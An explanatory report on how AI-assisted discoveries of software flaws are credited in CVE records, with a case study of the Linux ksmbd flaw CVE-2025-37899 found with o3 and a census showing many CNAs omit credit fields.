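# Counting and attributing AI-credited CVEs in public security advisories

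## How a software flaw gets a CVE number and a credit

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw in it has an identifier, such as CVE-2025-37899, and a public entry, called a CVE record, that describes the flaw and lists the affected products. The identifier lets a software maker, a hospital's IT department and a journalist be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

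Since 2025, AI has helped find a growing share of these flaws. Some CVE records, and some of the notices that software makers publish alongside them, name an AI tool, model or company in connection with the discovery. Such an entry is an AI-credited CVE, and several companies and researchers now keep running totals of them. The finders, maintainers and record-keepers behind each entry mostly weren't thinking about statistics, so it is unclear how well these totals measure what AI can do.

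### From discovery to patch

Suppose a small open-source library, Larkview, opens image files. Every file starts with the width of the picture, and Larkview relies on that number to decide how much memory to set aside. A file with a false width makes the library write past the end of that memory. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who builds the file carefully might be able to run code on the victim's computer.

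Whoever notices this would normally report it privately to Larkview's maintainers. A good report includes a file that triggers the crash. The maintainers test the file, work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, write a patch and release a new version. The finder keeps the flaw private until the release so that attackers don't learn of it before users can protect themselves.

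Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure, and the quiet period an embargo. Custom determines how long an embargo lasts. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, requires no particular disclosure policy, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) mention embargoes as a common arrangement without specifying a length. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, made a 90-day deadline well known, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long used 45 days. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway. A tally of published flaws can therefore run weeks or months behind the discoveries.

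### Who assigns the number

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations permitted to assign CVE identifiers and write the records. *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* (Kapko, 2026) reports that there are more than 550 CNAs. Many are software makers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national computer emergency teams, research firms, or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

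The CNA whose scope best fits the product, often the product's maker, has the right of first refusal to assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, one of the program's supervising organisations must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number.

Larkview's volunteer maintainers are not a CNA, but GitHub is. If they host their code there, they can write a security advisory, which is a notice that describes the flaw and its fix, and request a CVE identifier from the same page. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub published 2,903 CVE records in 2025, 35% more than the year before, while the CVE Program as a whole grew by 21%. The advisory also gets a GitHub identifier, which begins with GHSA (for GitHub Security Advisory), so the Larkview flaw may now have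 two identifiers.

For makers that belong to no such scheme, MITRE, the US non-profit that handles much of the CVE Program's daily work, acts as the CNA of last resort. It prefers the request to come from the maker, but it accepts one from the discoverer if the maker is unwilling or cannot be reached and the claim appears valid and new.

Letting makers number their own flaws creates a conflict of interest. Kapko's article is about Flock, a maker of licence-plate cameras that became a CNA in 2026. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, told Kapko that makers make sense in this role because they know the code and can tie a record to the affected versions and the fix. But they also write the description and often set the severity score, and an immature company may play a flaw down. The security researcher Zach Edwards described such CNAs as "essentially grading their own homework". The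 maker also influences whether a flaw gets a record at all, which affects any count of records.

The number of identifiers also depends on how a CNA decides what counts as a separate flaw. Under the rules, a CNA should assign one identifier to each flaw that a developer could fix independently, and a single identifier if it is unsure whether the flaws are independent. If ten photo apps include Larkview's faulty code, they share one CVE. If Larkview also mishandles the picture's height, in separate code with its own fix, that flaw should get a second CVE.

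CNAs do not always give each distinct flaw its own identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record a discussion of entries that bundle several flaws under one. The board asked for a draft changing the relevant "SHOULD" in the rules to "MUST", and for a way to deal with CNAs that don't comply.

### The record and its copies

When the patched version of Larkview comes out, the maintainers publish their advisory and the CNA publishes the CVE record. The CNA should ideally publish the record within 24 hours of making the identifier public, and must do so within 72. The record has to include at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description, and a link to another public page about the flaw.

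An identifier is reserved until its record is published. After that, a CNA can still reject it, for instance because two CNAs numbered the same flaw or because the flaw turns out not to exist, so a tally can shrink later. *CVE Records States and Tags*, a CVE Program podcast episode, distinguishes rejection from the "disputed" tag, which can stay on a record indefinitely. The year in an identifier may be the year of disclosure, publication or reservation, so a record with a 2025 number can appear in 2026.

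Other databases then copy the record. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, lists every CVE, and until April 2026 NIST aimed to add severity scores and product lists to all of them. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that its staff could not keep pace, even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST now gives priority to three groups: flaws with evidence of use in real attacks, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. The rest stay in the NVD, often without NIST's additions.

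OSV, short for Open Source Vulnerabilities, is a machine-readable format and a database for flaws in open-source packages. The database gathers advisories from GitHub and other sources and ties them to exact package versions. An OSV entry for the Larkview flaw would list the other identifiers as aliases. Someone who pooled results from GitHub, the NVD and OSV without matching those aliases would count the flaw three times.

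### A name, and no measure of danger

A CVE identifier shows that a CNA judged a flaw to be real. It does not indicate severity, and the rules do not require every record to include a severity score. Under the rules, a CNA that is unsure whether to assign an identifier should lean towards assigning one.

Few of the flaws that get a CVE number go on to cause known harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which are flaws with evidence of use in attacks. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, keeps a broader list of the same kind. GitHub compared the roughly 4,100 advisories it reviewed in 2025 with CISA's catalogue, which included 16 of the 1,629 flaws with a high or critical severity score and two with a moderate score. These counts may rise, because attacks can come to light long after an advisory, but they would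 have to rise a great deal before a CVE number was a good sign that a flaw is dangerous.

Many bugs that developers fix never get a CVE number. Most don't qualify because they have no effect on security. A CNA must not assign a number to a flaw that nobody is going to make public. Maintainers may also fix a small flaw without reporting it. GitHub suspects that low-impact flaws are more common than its figures show, because researchers and maintainers often don't think they are worth reporting.

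Company policy can also keep a flaw out of the catalogue. OpenAI, a CNA for its own products, limits its policy to flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes (OpenAI, 2025). If one of its models found a bug in the company's own code during a routine internal check, the policy would not cover it, however serious it was.

Projects differ greatly in how many CVEs they publish. The organisation behind a program called WeGIA published 130 through GitHub in 2025, its first year of doing so. XWiki was second with 40. These totals don't show whether WeGIA had far more flaws or whether somebody looked hard at it and its maintainers requested a CVE number for each flaw found.

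### Where the credit goes

A discoverer's name can appear in several places. The maintainers may thank the finder in the advisory. The CNA may fill in the record's optional credits field. According to lmodel's *Slot*, a technical reference for the record format, this field can acknowledge people, organisations or tools for research, discovery, remediation or coordination, so a name there need not be the discoverer's. The developer who writes the patch may add a line to the commit message, the note that accompanies a code change. In the Linux kernel, the line begins with "Reported-by". The finder may also publish a blog post, which is often the only source of detail about the search.

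The prose description is the only part of a CVE record where the CVE Program forbids CNAs to credit people, organisations or tools. If CNAs have followed this rule, a keyword search for the names of AI models that covers only the descriptions should find no discovery credits.

The credits in the other places don't have to match. Larkview's advisory might thank a researcher by name, the commit might name a colleague who passed the report on, and the researcher might explain on a blog that a language model spotted the bug.

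Credit works this way because it began as a courtesy. Finders who report a flaw privately give up the chance to publish at once, and part of what they get in return is public thanks, which help with jobs and standing among colleagues. Bounty schemes add money, usually for the first person to report a given flaw, which gives finders a reason to establish who was first but no reason to describe their tools. Researchers have no more duty to mention an AI model than a debugger, while a company that sells an AI bug-finder has a strong incentive to mention it. AI credits will therefore tend to over-represent the people who gain from giving them, though it is hard to tell from the credits by how much.

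The CVE Program's board has noticed that AI strains these customs. At its 19 August meeting, it decided to convene a small group to examine credit, duplicate findings and the remits of CNAs in AI-enabled discovery, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). The group was to propose adjustments or confirm that none were needed.

### What "found by AI" can mean

An AI system can do any or all of these jobs: help choose which code to examine, propose a bug, confirm it, write the report and write the patch. A suspected flaw that a model has reported but nobody has checked is only a candidate, and it matters a lot who checks it and when.

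The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for large AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover. They must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, and check for duplicates. They may not number flaws in the products of a maker that is a CNA. If the maker is not a CNA, they must give another CNA 72 hours to act. The program encourages them to use AI to judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw and to propose a fix. It also asks for a CVE record for every qualifying flaw they disclose, "regardless of severity level", which is likely to add minor flaws to the catalogue.

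Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes counts of what its own tools find, has also tried sending out bug reports without human review. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reported that its OSS Scanner sends model-written reports directly to open-source projects that opt in, so the maintainers are the first people to look at them.

Larkview's flaw could have come to light in any of these ways:

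- A researcher already distrusts the code that reads the width, pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether the arithmetic is safe. The model points out the mistake. The researcher builds a file that triggers the crash and writes the report.
- An AI company sets an agent to work on a thousand libraries. The agent picks Larkview, finds the mistake, produces the crashing file and drafts both report and patch. An employee reads everything through before sending it.
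- A researcher finds the crash with a fuzzer, an ordinary program that feeds in huge numbers of malformed files. A language model then explains the crash and writes the report in good English.
- A researcher finds the width bug by reading the code and asks a model for a patch. While writing it, the model notices that Larkview makes the same mistake with the height.

Any of the four cases could end in a credit to "a researcher, with" a named model, to the researcher or the company's employee alone, or to no one. In the third case, if the credit names the model, a tally based on the credit alone would include an AI discovery even though the fuzzer found the flaw. In the fourth, the AI found one of the two flaws, but the tally may rise by zero, one or two, depending on whether the CNA gives the height bug its own CVE number and whom the maintainers credit for each flaw.

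## The Linux SMB flaw found with o3, and a record that does not mention it

CVE-2025-37899 is a flaw in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs on millions of servers. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, found it in April 2025 with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. Heelan (2025) explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he was testing o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand when the model found another that he didn't know about. He published his prompts, the code he gave the model, the number of runs and some of the output, which show in unusual detail who did what, but almost none of this is in the CVE record.

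### Two connections, one session

The flaw is in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using SMB, the protocol behind Windows file sharing. When a client connects and logs in, the server creates a session in memory. The session has a pointer, `sess->user`, that holds the memory address of a smaller object describing the user.

From version 3.0 of the protocol, a client can open a second connection and bind it to the session it already has. The server may then work on requests from both connections at once, each in its own thread. According to o3's report, which Heelan reproduces, the trouble arises like this:

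1. The client logs in on one connection and binds a second connection to the same session.
2. On the second connection, it sends an ordinary request, such as a write to a file, and thread A starts work on it. The server adds one to a counter that keeps the session in memory while thread A needs it. The user object has no such counter.
3. On the first connection, the client logs off. Thread B waits for any unfinished requests on that connection, but doesn't check the second one. It then frees the user object, which means that the kernel can reuse the memory for something else.
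4. Thread A, still busy with the write, looks up the user object.

This is a use-after-free. Thread A may now be reading memory with different contents, and an attacker who controls those contents might be able to run code inside the kernel. Thread B then sets the pointer to null. If thread A reads the pointer after that, the system probably just crashes.

The affected versions start with Linux 5.15, released in 2021, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37899* (2025), a copy of the NVD entry. The bug is easy to overlook because the logoff code frees the object and clears the pointer, which looks correct on its own. To notice the bug, a reader has to remember that another connection may be using the same session. Heelan knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of this kind.

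### Eight hits in a hundred runs

Heelan had started auditing ksmbd as a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, he tried it on the bugs from that audit. The one he describes, CVE-2025-37778, is also a use-after-free of the user object, but it occurs when a client logs in through Kerberos, an authentication system common in company networks. If the session is already valid, the server frees the old user object and calls a function that should supply a new one. An attacker can make that function fail before it does so. The server is then left with a pointer to the freed memory, which later code uses.

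Heelan considered this bug a good benchmark because it is neither trivial nor extremely hard. Finding it requires working out how to trigger the free, how to prevent the replacement, and where else the code uses the pointer. He could still explain it all to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug-finder, so he selected the code by a rule that a program could follow. He took the handler for the login command, the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives and dispatches requests, about 3,300 lines in total. The rule relied on some hindsight, because he chose a depth of three to include everything needed to understand the flaw. In the prompt, he described ksmbd, told o3 to look for use-after-frees, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He hadn't tested whether this wording helped and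 compared it to saying a prayer. The model had no tools, so it could not run code.

Because a model's answers vary, Heelan sent the same query 100 times. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or some runs were counted twice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan reads this as a twofold to threefold improvement for o3 over Sonnet 3.7, but with counts this small, the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

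Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once, about 12,000 lines with the connection code. In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug in the logoff handler, which he had not known about. Willison (2025), who wrote the command-line tool that Heelan used for the queries, gives the count as one run in 100. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which would fit two correct reports in 100 runs.

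At that rate, whether o3 finds the flaw depends heavily on luck. If it had a 1% chance of spotting the logoff flaw in any one run, 100 runs would all miss it more than a third of the time.

These numbers are now out of date. In April 2026, the security company Vidoc Security tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could rediscover a known flaw in the FreeBSD kernel, and each succeeded in all three runs, according to its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*. The flaw was different, so the results aren't directly comparable with Heelan's 8 in 100, but the gap is very large.

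### What Heelan did and what o3 did

Heelan chose the target, which he already knew had bugs. He decided which code o3 would see and which class of bug it should look for. He set up the 100 runs, read the output, and recognised that one report was new and correct. He also wrote the patch.

o3 did the part in the middle. From 12,000 lines of code it picked out the logoff handler, connected it with session binding, and explained the bug clearly enough to convince an expert. Nobody had told it that this handler was faulty, because nobody involved knew. That is a real discovery by any ordinary use of the word, though Heelan had narrowed the search a great deal, and the new flaw involved the same object as the one he had found himself.

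The work of reading o3's bug reports is easy to undervalue. In a Hacker News discussion, *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* (2025), a user called Retr0id pointed out that Heelan's familiarity with the code helped him tell real bugs from false reports. Somebody without that knowledge would have had many confidently worded reports and no quick way to sort them. Another user, moyix, suggested that an agent could check its own reports by sending inputs to the unmodified server until a memory-error detector reported an error. Heelan's post describes no such test for the logoff flaw, and he seems to have judged the report by comparing it with the code.

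o3 also helped with something that a discovery credit would not cover. Heelan's first patch for the Kerberos flaw set the pointer to null straight after the free. When he read the report on the logoff flaw, he realised that this was not enough. The logoff handler already did the same thing and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the object in the short gap between the two steps. Heelan had even made use of session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but he hadn't thought of it here. He went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some repeated his mistake while others had avoided it. In theory, he wrote, he would have done a better job with o3 than without it. He doubted, though, that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice.

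Heelan also wrote a second patch for the Kerberos code, which closed that gap. Its message describes the problem he says o3 made him see. The gap has its own identifier, CVE-2025-37924, and OSV's *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in kerberos authentication* (2025) shows that its record was published on the same day as the logoff flaw's. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, merged the two patches together. Heelan's post doesn't mention CVE-2025-37924, so o3's part in it is a fairly safe inference.

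If the inference is right, o3 contributed to two CVE records, once by finding a flaw and once by exposing a bad fix. Even the number of flaws is open to argument, because openEuler, a Linux distribution, lists its copy of the second patch under CVE-2025-37778, the number of the original Kerberos flaw.

### The commit and the record

Heelan's Linux kernel commit of 25 April 2025 deletes the four lines in which the logoff handler frees the user object. The commit message explains the bug in two sentences, followed by Heelan's sign-off as the author, an acknowledgement from the ksmbd maintainer Namjae Jeon, and a sign-off from Steve French, who passed the patch on. The message has no "Reported-by" line and does not mention o3.

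The line is probably missing because Heelan wrote the patch himself and had nobody else to credit. When Jeon fixed another ksmbd flaw that Heelan had reported, Jeon's commit included the line with Heelan's name. Heelan's commit of 15 April 2025, which fixes the Kerberos flaw he found by hand, also lacks the line and looks just like his commit for the logoff flaw. A reader with only the two commits could not tell which bug a language model had found.

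The kernel project, which is the CNA for Linux, published the CVE record on 20 May. OSV's *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff* (2025), a copy generated from that record, has no credits field. Its description repeats the commit message after a standard opening and mentions neither Heelan nor o3. Copies can lose fields, but an original record from the same CNA has no credits field either. That record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), covers the Kerberos flaw, which Heelan found without AI. The omission for the logoff flaw therefore probably has more to do with how the kernel project writes its records than with reluctance to mention a model.

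The only traces of o3 in the logoff record are two reference links, one to Heelan's post and one to the Hacker News discussion. The change history in cvefeed.io's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) shows that the record first linked only to kernel commits. Heelan published his post on 22 May, and on 24 May an organisation identified there only by a long code added both links. The same code appears in MITRE's record of the Kerberos flaw, where it belongs to the "CVE Program Container", a section for additions from the CVE Program. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) likewise gives "CVE" as the source of the two links, and kernel.org as the source of the commits.

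So for the first four days, nothing in the record pointed to AI. The two links added later aren't credits, either. GCVE's copy shows that the NVD had tagged both "Exploit" by December 2025, although Heelan's post contains no attack code. The site cvefeed.io, which collects GitHub repositories that mention a CVE number, counted 11 public exploits for the flaw, and its list includes a weekly digest of AI news.

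A developer can disclose AI help in a patch without the disclosure reaching the kernel's permanent history. Montgomery (2026) noted in a patch for *ksmbd* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had suggested parts of the fix. But he put the note below a line of three dashes, and Git, the system that stores the kernel's history, discards any text between that line and the code changes when a maintainer applies an emailed patch.

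### What the press said

News sites mentioned the AI but credited the discovery differently. Beebom and Linuxiac credited the model in their headlines, *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* and *ChatGPT's o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code*. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about or haven't yet fixed.) Tech Monitor credited Heelan, who had "leveraged" o3. Mualem (2025) wrote that the flaw was discovered "using" a language model and, in the next sentence, "by" Heelan, in *Linux Kernel SMB 0-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 Uncovered Using ChatGPT o3*, a blog post for the security company Upwind.

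Journalists can't fairly be blamed for writing that o3 found the flaw, because Heelan wrote it too. In his title and opening line, he describes finding the flaw with o3. A paragraph later he refers to the vulnerability o3 found, and one of his headings is "o3 finds a 0-day". Either wording is defensible, but "o3 found the flaw" leaves out the conditions, most importantly the hundred runs and the expert who read the results.

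Some of the coverage also broadened the claim. Heelan had limited it to flaws that depend on concurrent connections, and had qualified it with "as far as I'm aware". Beebom reported it as the first time an AI model had discovered a security flaw in a system as complex as the Linux kernel.

Linuxiac and Tech Monitor called the flaw critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three severity scores, all below the 9.0 at which "critical" begins: 4.7 from Red Hat, 7.8 from the NVD and 8.8 from the official CVE record. Red Hat and the NVD assume that the attacker already has access to the machine, while the official score is based on an attack over the network. Red Hat also thinks the flaw can only crash the system. The Kerberos flaw, which Heelan found by hand, has an official score of 9.8.

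### What a keyword search would find

Searching CVE descriptions and credits for the names of AI companies and models would miss CVE-2025-37899, because its description contains none and its record has no credits field. Searching the reference links as well helps only a little. The address of Heelan's post contains "o3" but not "OpenAI", "GPT", "LLM" or "AI", and the Hacker News address ends in a number.

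A search for "o3" would therefore find the record if it covered the links and was run after 24 May 2025. It would also return some irrelevant records, because -O3 is a common compiler setting. Someone drawing up a list of keywords might reasonably leave "o3" out.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-37899* has the same description as the NVD's record but different links. They leave out Heelan's post but include his GitHub repository, whose name begins with "o3_finds", and a news story with "discovered using frontier AI" in its URL. A search of descriptions and links for "AI" as a separate word would therefore find the flaw in Tenable's copy but miss it in the NVD's.

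Following the links would work better, since Heelan's post mentions o3 in its first sentence. But a program that credited o3 with every CVE number on the page would credit it with too many flaws. The post also reports that o3 found CVE-2025-37778 in 8 out of 100 runs, but Heelan had already found that flaw by hand.

One researcher's work on one piece of software could add zero to three CVEs to a tally. A search of descriptions and credits would find none. A careful reader of the post would count one, or two if they noticed the record for the inadequate fix. Mistakenly including the benchmark as well would bring the count to three.

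The zero is a false negative, since the flaw belongs in the count. The omission is worrying because it happened even though Heelan documented his use of AI so thoroughly. If he had submitted the same patch without writing the post, the flaw would still have a CVE number, but nobody outside his circle would have had reason to connect it with o3. A keyword tally does not show how many such cases exist.

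## How often CVE records say who found the flaw

The CVE record for Heelan's logoff flaw has no credits field, which is common. In August 2026, a researcher checked two weeks of new CVE records and found that more than half lacked the field. Several of the largest CNAs left it out every time, so a search of credits would miss even hundreds of AI-found flaws in the software they cover.

### What the credits field can hold

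The field is a list, according to lmodel, so one record can credit several parties. Each entry has a free-text name and can also have a role. lmodel's *Enum* gives ten roles. A finder identifies the flaw, a reporter notifies the software maker or a CNA, an analyst validates the flaw or its severity, and a coordinator helps organise the response. A remediation developer prepares the fix, a remediation reviewer reviews it, and a remediation verifier tests it. A sponsor supports the work. "Tool" is for the names of tools used in discovery, and "other" covers any remaining role.

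Suppose a researcher finds the width bug in Larkview, the invented image library, by showing the code to Claude. The CNA could fairly list the researcher as finder and Claude as tool. But if an agent picked Larkview, found the bug and wrote the report by itself, the CNA could reasonably list it as either a tool or a finder. The "tool" role also doesn't separate AI from ordinary software, such as fuzzers or CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis program, which searches code for patterns that people have written in advance.

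The credit field has no separate place for a model's version, so the version appears only if somebody types it into the name. The field also can't record how much of the work the AI did. If a record credits a researcher and Claude, their entries would look the same whether Claude found the bug alone or only tidied up the report, provided the CNA gave Claude the same role in both cases.

A CNA can use the analyst role to credit the person who validated a flaw, but the entry doesn't show whether that person checked it before the maintainers had to deal with it. If a record lists no analyst, a reader can't tell whether nobody checked the flaw or nobody filled in the role.

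### Two weeks of records

The August census is the work of Anas Mohiuddin Syed, who posted it to oss-security, a mailing list for security in open-source software. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, counted all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window, without sampling. Credits appeared in 2,294 of them, or 46.9%. The average conceals enormous differences between CNAs:

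| CNA | Records | With credits | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 | 0% |
| Linux kernel | 416 | 0 | 0% |
| MITRE | 86 | 0 | 0% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 | 57% |
| Apache | 96 | 60 | 63% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 | 92% |
| VulDB | 291 | 290 | 99.7% |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 | 100% |
| All others | 2,034 | 1,086 | 53% |

GitHub, Microsoft, the Linux kernel and MITRE published 1,510 of these records, or 31% of the total. No search of the credits field could find an AI discovery among them. Without those four CNAs, 68% of records would have credits.

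The 31% may be slightly high for an average two-week period. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database and numbering scheme based in Luxembourg, counted 3,954 records from Microsoft over 180 days, or about 308 every two weeks. Syed's window had 438, perhaps because it included one of Microsoft's large monthly releases. With 308 Microsoft records, the four CNAs' share would be 29%.

VulnCheck, VulDB and WPScan published 23% of the records but 46% of those with credits. WPScan covers WordPress and its plugins, and VulDB takes submissions from the public. Both depend on outside finders, which is probably why they name them so often. Searching credits for AI tools will therefore cover WordPress plugins well but miss Windows and the Linux kernel.

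This could bias estimates of AI's share, because there is no reason to expect AI to find the same proportion of flaws everywhere. As an invented example, suppose AI found 30% of the flaws in the four CNAs' records and 5% of the rest, and that all credits were accurate. The true overall share would be nearly 13%. A search would find AI credits in 5% of the records that had any credits, and generalising from these would underestimate the true share by a factor of more than two. If the percentages were reversed, the estimate would be too high.

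Changes in how often records credit a finder can also distort trends. If GitHub started filling in the credit field, the number of AI-credited CVEs could jump even if AI use hadn't increased.

### Credits that exist and get lost

GitHub's zero is the strangest in the table because GitHub already has the information. It asks reporters whom to credit, waits for those people to accept, and then displays their names on the advisory page. It also supplies the names through its advisories API, but they don't appear in the CVE record.

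Syed looked at 238 CVE records from GitHub whose advisories publicly credit somebody. None had a credits field. All 238 had a severity score and a weakness type, which are optional in the CVE format, as credits are, so a policy of exporting only required fields can't explain the omission. The OSV format also has a place for credits, but Syed found none in the 302 OSV files that GitHub had exported for the same group of advisories.

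Someone reported the missing credits to GitHub in January 2023. GitHub replied that March that including them in the files would have doubled or tripled the project's work. It said it had cut that part "for now" and would prioritize it in a future quarter. The issue was still open when Syed posted the census, three years and seven months after the report.

Syed does not allege bad intent and offers an innocent explanation. Filling in the severity and weakness is an ordinary step when a maintainer writes an advisory on GitHub, while the documentation presents credit as optional. An exporter that handled only the fields people nearly always fill in would produce the same pattern.

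Anyone counting AI-credited CVEs can recover GitHub's credits by querying the advisories API for each flaw. The count would still miss some AI involvement, because a model can't accept a credit. Presumably the credit goes to the researcher who used the model, unless a company runs a GitHub account in the tool's name.

The NVD loses credits too, and a CNA can't prevent this because the NVD's format has no credits field. Syed looked up 43 credited CVE records in the NVD's current API and found all of them, but none included its credits, not even the 14 that the NVD had marked as analysed. The sample is small, but the missing field affects every record.

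Many people treat the NVD as the standard source for CVE data. A keyword search there covers only descriptions and reference links, so it shows a crediting rate of zero even for WPScan, which credits finders in all of its CVE records.

### An argument on the mailing list

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who helps run the kernel's CNA, replied within four hours that the gap was well known (Greg KH, 2026). He wrote that almost all fields in a CVE record are optional, and that most CNAs leave out the credit field for various reasons, "not the least being the amount of squabbling" over who should get the credit. He added that anyone who objected could complain to the CNA or help the CVE Program make more fields mandatory.

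Syed is right that the CVE Program leaves much of the record's content to the CNA. It is harder to judge whether most CNAs leave out credits, because he published totals for only a handful of named CNAs. Counted by record, the split between those with credits and those without is close to even.

Syed conceded the point about optional fields. If agreeing on who found a bug causes so much trouble, Syed added, that would explain GitHub's zero better than a limited exporter does, and would be a reason not to make the field mandatory. Syed planned to raise the separate problem of losses in the NVD with NIST, in its open consultation on the database's future.

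Kroah-Hartman had lost patience by then and wrote, "Ah, I'm talking to a bot". He added that the squabbling happens with people and that he would stop responding. It is unclear from the exchange whether an AI system wrote Syed's side. Either way, anyone can rerun the count, because Syed published the scripts, the lists of identifiers and the raw responses from the databases. However, the figures come from a single author and cover only a fortnight.

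Syed probably conceded too much. Disputes over credit are a plausible reason for the kernel project to avoid the field, because it would have to decide whom to name. At GitHub, the credited people have already accepted and their names are on a public web page before the CVE record comes out. Copying those names into another file shouldn't start a new dispute, and in 2023 GitHub gave the amount of work as its reason for not doing so.

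Even a small CNA can include credits with roles in its records. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the Erlang programming language, did so in all 18 of its records in Syed's data. It used cvelib, a free command-line tool that Red Hat's security team maintains.

### XBOW's missing credit

Microsoft names finders on its own website, so its zero also hides credits that exist. One of them belongs to an AI product.

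XBOW sells an AI agent, also called XBOW, that attacks software to find weaknesses. According to a post on the company's blog, *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026), Microsoft credited XBOW in March 2026 with finding CVE-2026-21536. The flaw let an attacker run code on the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program, an online service. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, also attributed the discovery to XBOW on the day of Microsoft's monthly release.

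The CVE record, which GCVE reproduces in full, has no credits field. The NVD's copy has none either, although the NVD had marked the record as analysed. The record does include a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and the type of weakness, which is that the service accepted uploads of dangerous file types. Its description only repeats the title.

CISA added its own assessment to the record, covering only how easily attackers could exploit the flaw and how much damage they could do. The CVE format lets approved organisations add information in a separate section, and lmodel's reference shows that this section can also hold credits. An approved organisation other than Microsoft could therefore have supplied the missing name.

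The record's only link goes to Microsoft's advisory. A reader who followed it and found XBOW's name would still have to know that XBOW is an AI product, because the name contains neither "AI" nor the name of a well-known model. XBOW's name also appears in at least one other database, where Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23569 · Microsoft · Devices Pricing Program* (2026) has "Xbow" directly under the title.

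A count that relied on credits would also put XBOW's total too low. GCVE's *XBOW*, a page in its index of credited names, lists three records, one each for Z-Push, which synchronises email with phones; a Palo Alto Networks product; and the database Apache Druid. Besides the Microsoft flaw from March, Waisman lists two more, both in Bing. Adding these three Microsoft flaws would double the total to six.

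Even with Microsoft's credit, it is hard to tell exactly what the AI did. Waisman writes that the agent found the flaws autonomously and without access to source code. But XBOW has withheld the technical details at Microsoft's request, so outsiders can't see how XBOW's staff set up the search or checked the result. The company and the agent also share a name, so the credit would look the same however much the staff had helped.

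The CVE record tags this flaw as being in a service that only its maker hosts, and Windows users had nothing to install. Ben McCarthy, an engineer at the security company Immersive, was therefore not quite right when he told Krebs on Security that it was among the first flaws found by an AI agent to get a CVE "attributed to the Windows operating system".

There were other cases like XBOW's. In April, Microsoft said it had credited one flaw in that month's release to an Anthropic researcher using Claude, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. By May, Microsoft (2026) was crediting "a number" of flaws to outside researchers who had worked with AI. It had also found many flaws itself using AI, including a new system that scans code with several models. It gave no figure for either. Three months later, Syed found no credits in any of its 438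 records.

### One finder under many names

When records do include credits, the credits are free text, so one finder can appear under several names. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, runs an index that groups vulnerability records and advisories by the exact wording of the credit. Its page for ZAST.AI, a company that finds bugs with AI, lists only the 15 records that use that exact spelling. A credit to "ZAST" or "the ZAST.AI team" would appear on a separate page.

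Claude is a harder case. A search for "aude" in CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits* returned 49 names. Eight of the top ten refer to Claude, each in a different way:

| Wording of the credit | Records and advisories |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 (1M context) | 39 |
| Seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic" | 31 |
| Alex Gaynor in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research | 29 |
| Claude and Ada Logics | 14 |
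| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |
| The ASF using Claude Agents | 13 |
| Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research | 12 |
| A full sentence about finding the issue with Claude agents | 8 |

The other two are Matthew Gaudet and Subhash Paudel, whose surnames also contain "aude". Searching for "Claude" would exclude them, but not people whose first name is Claude.

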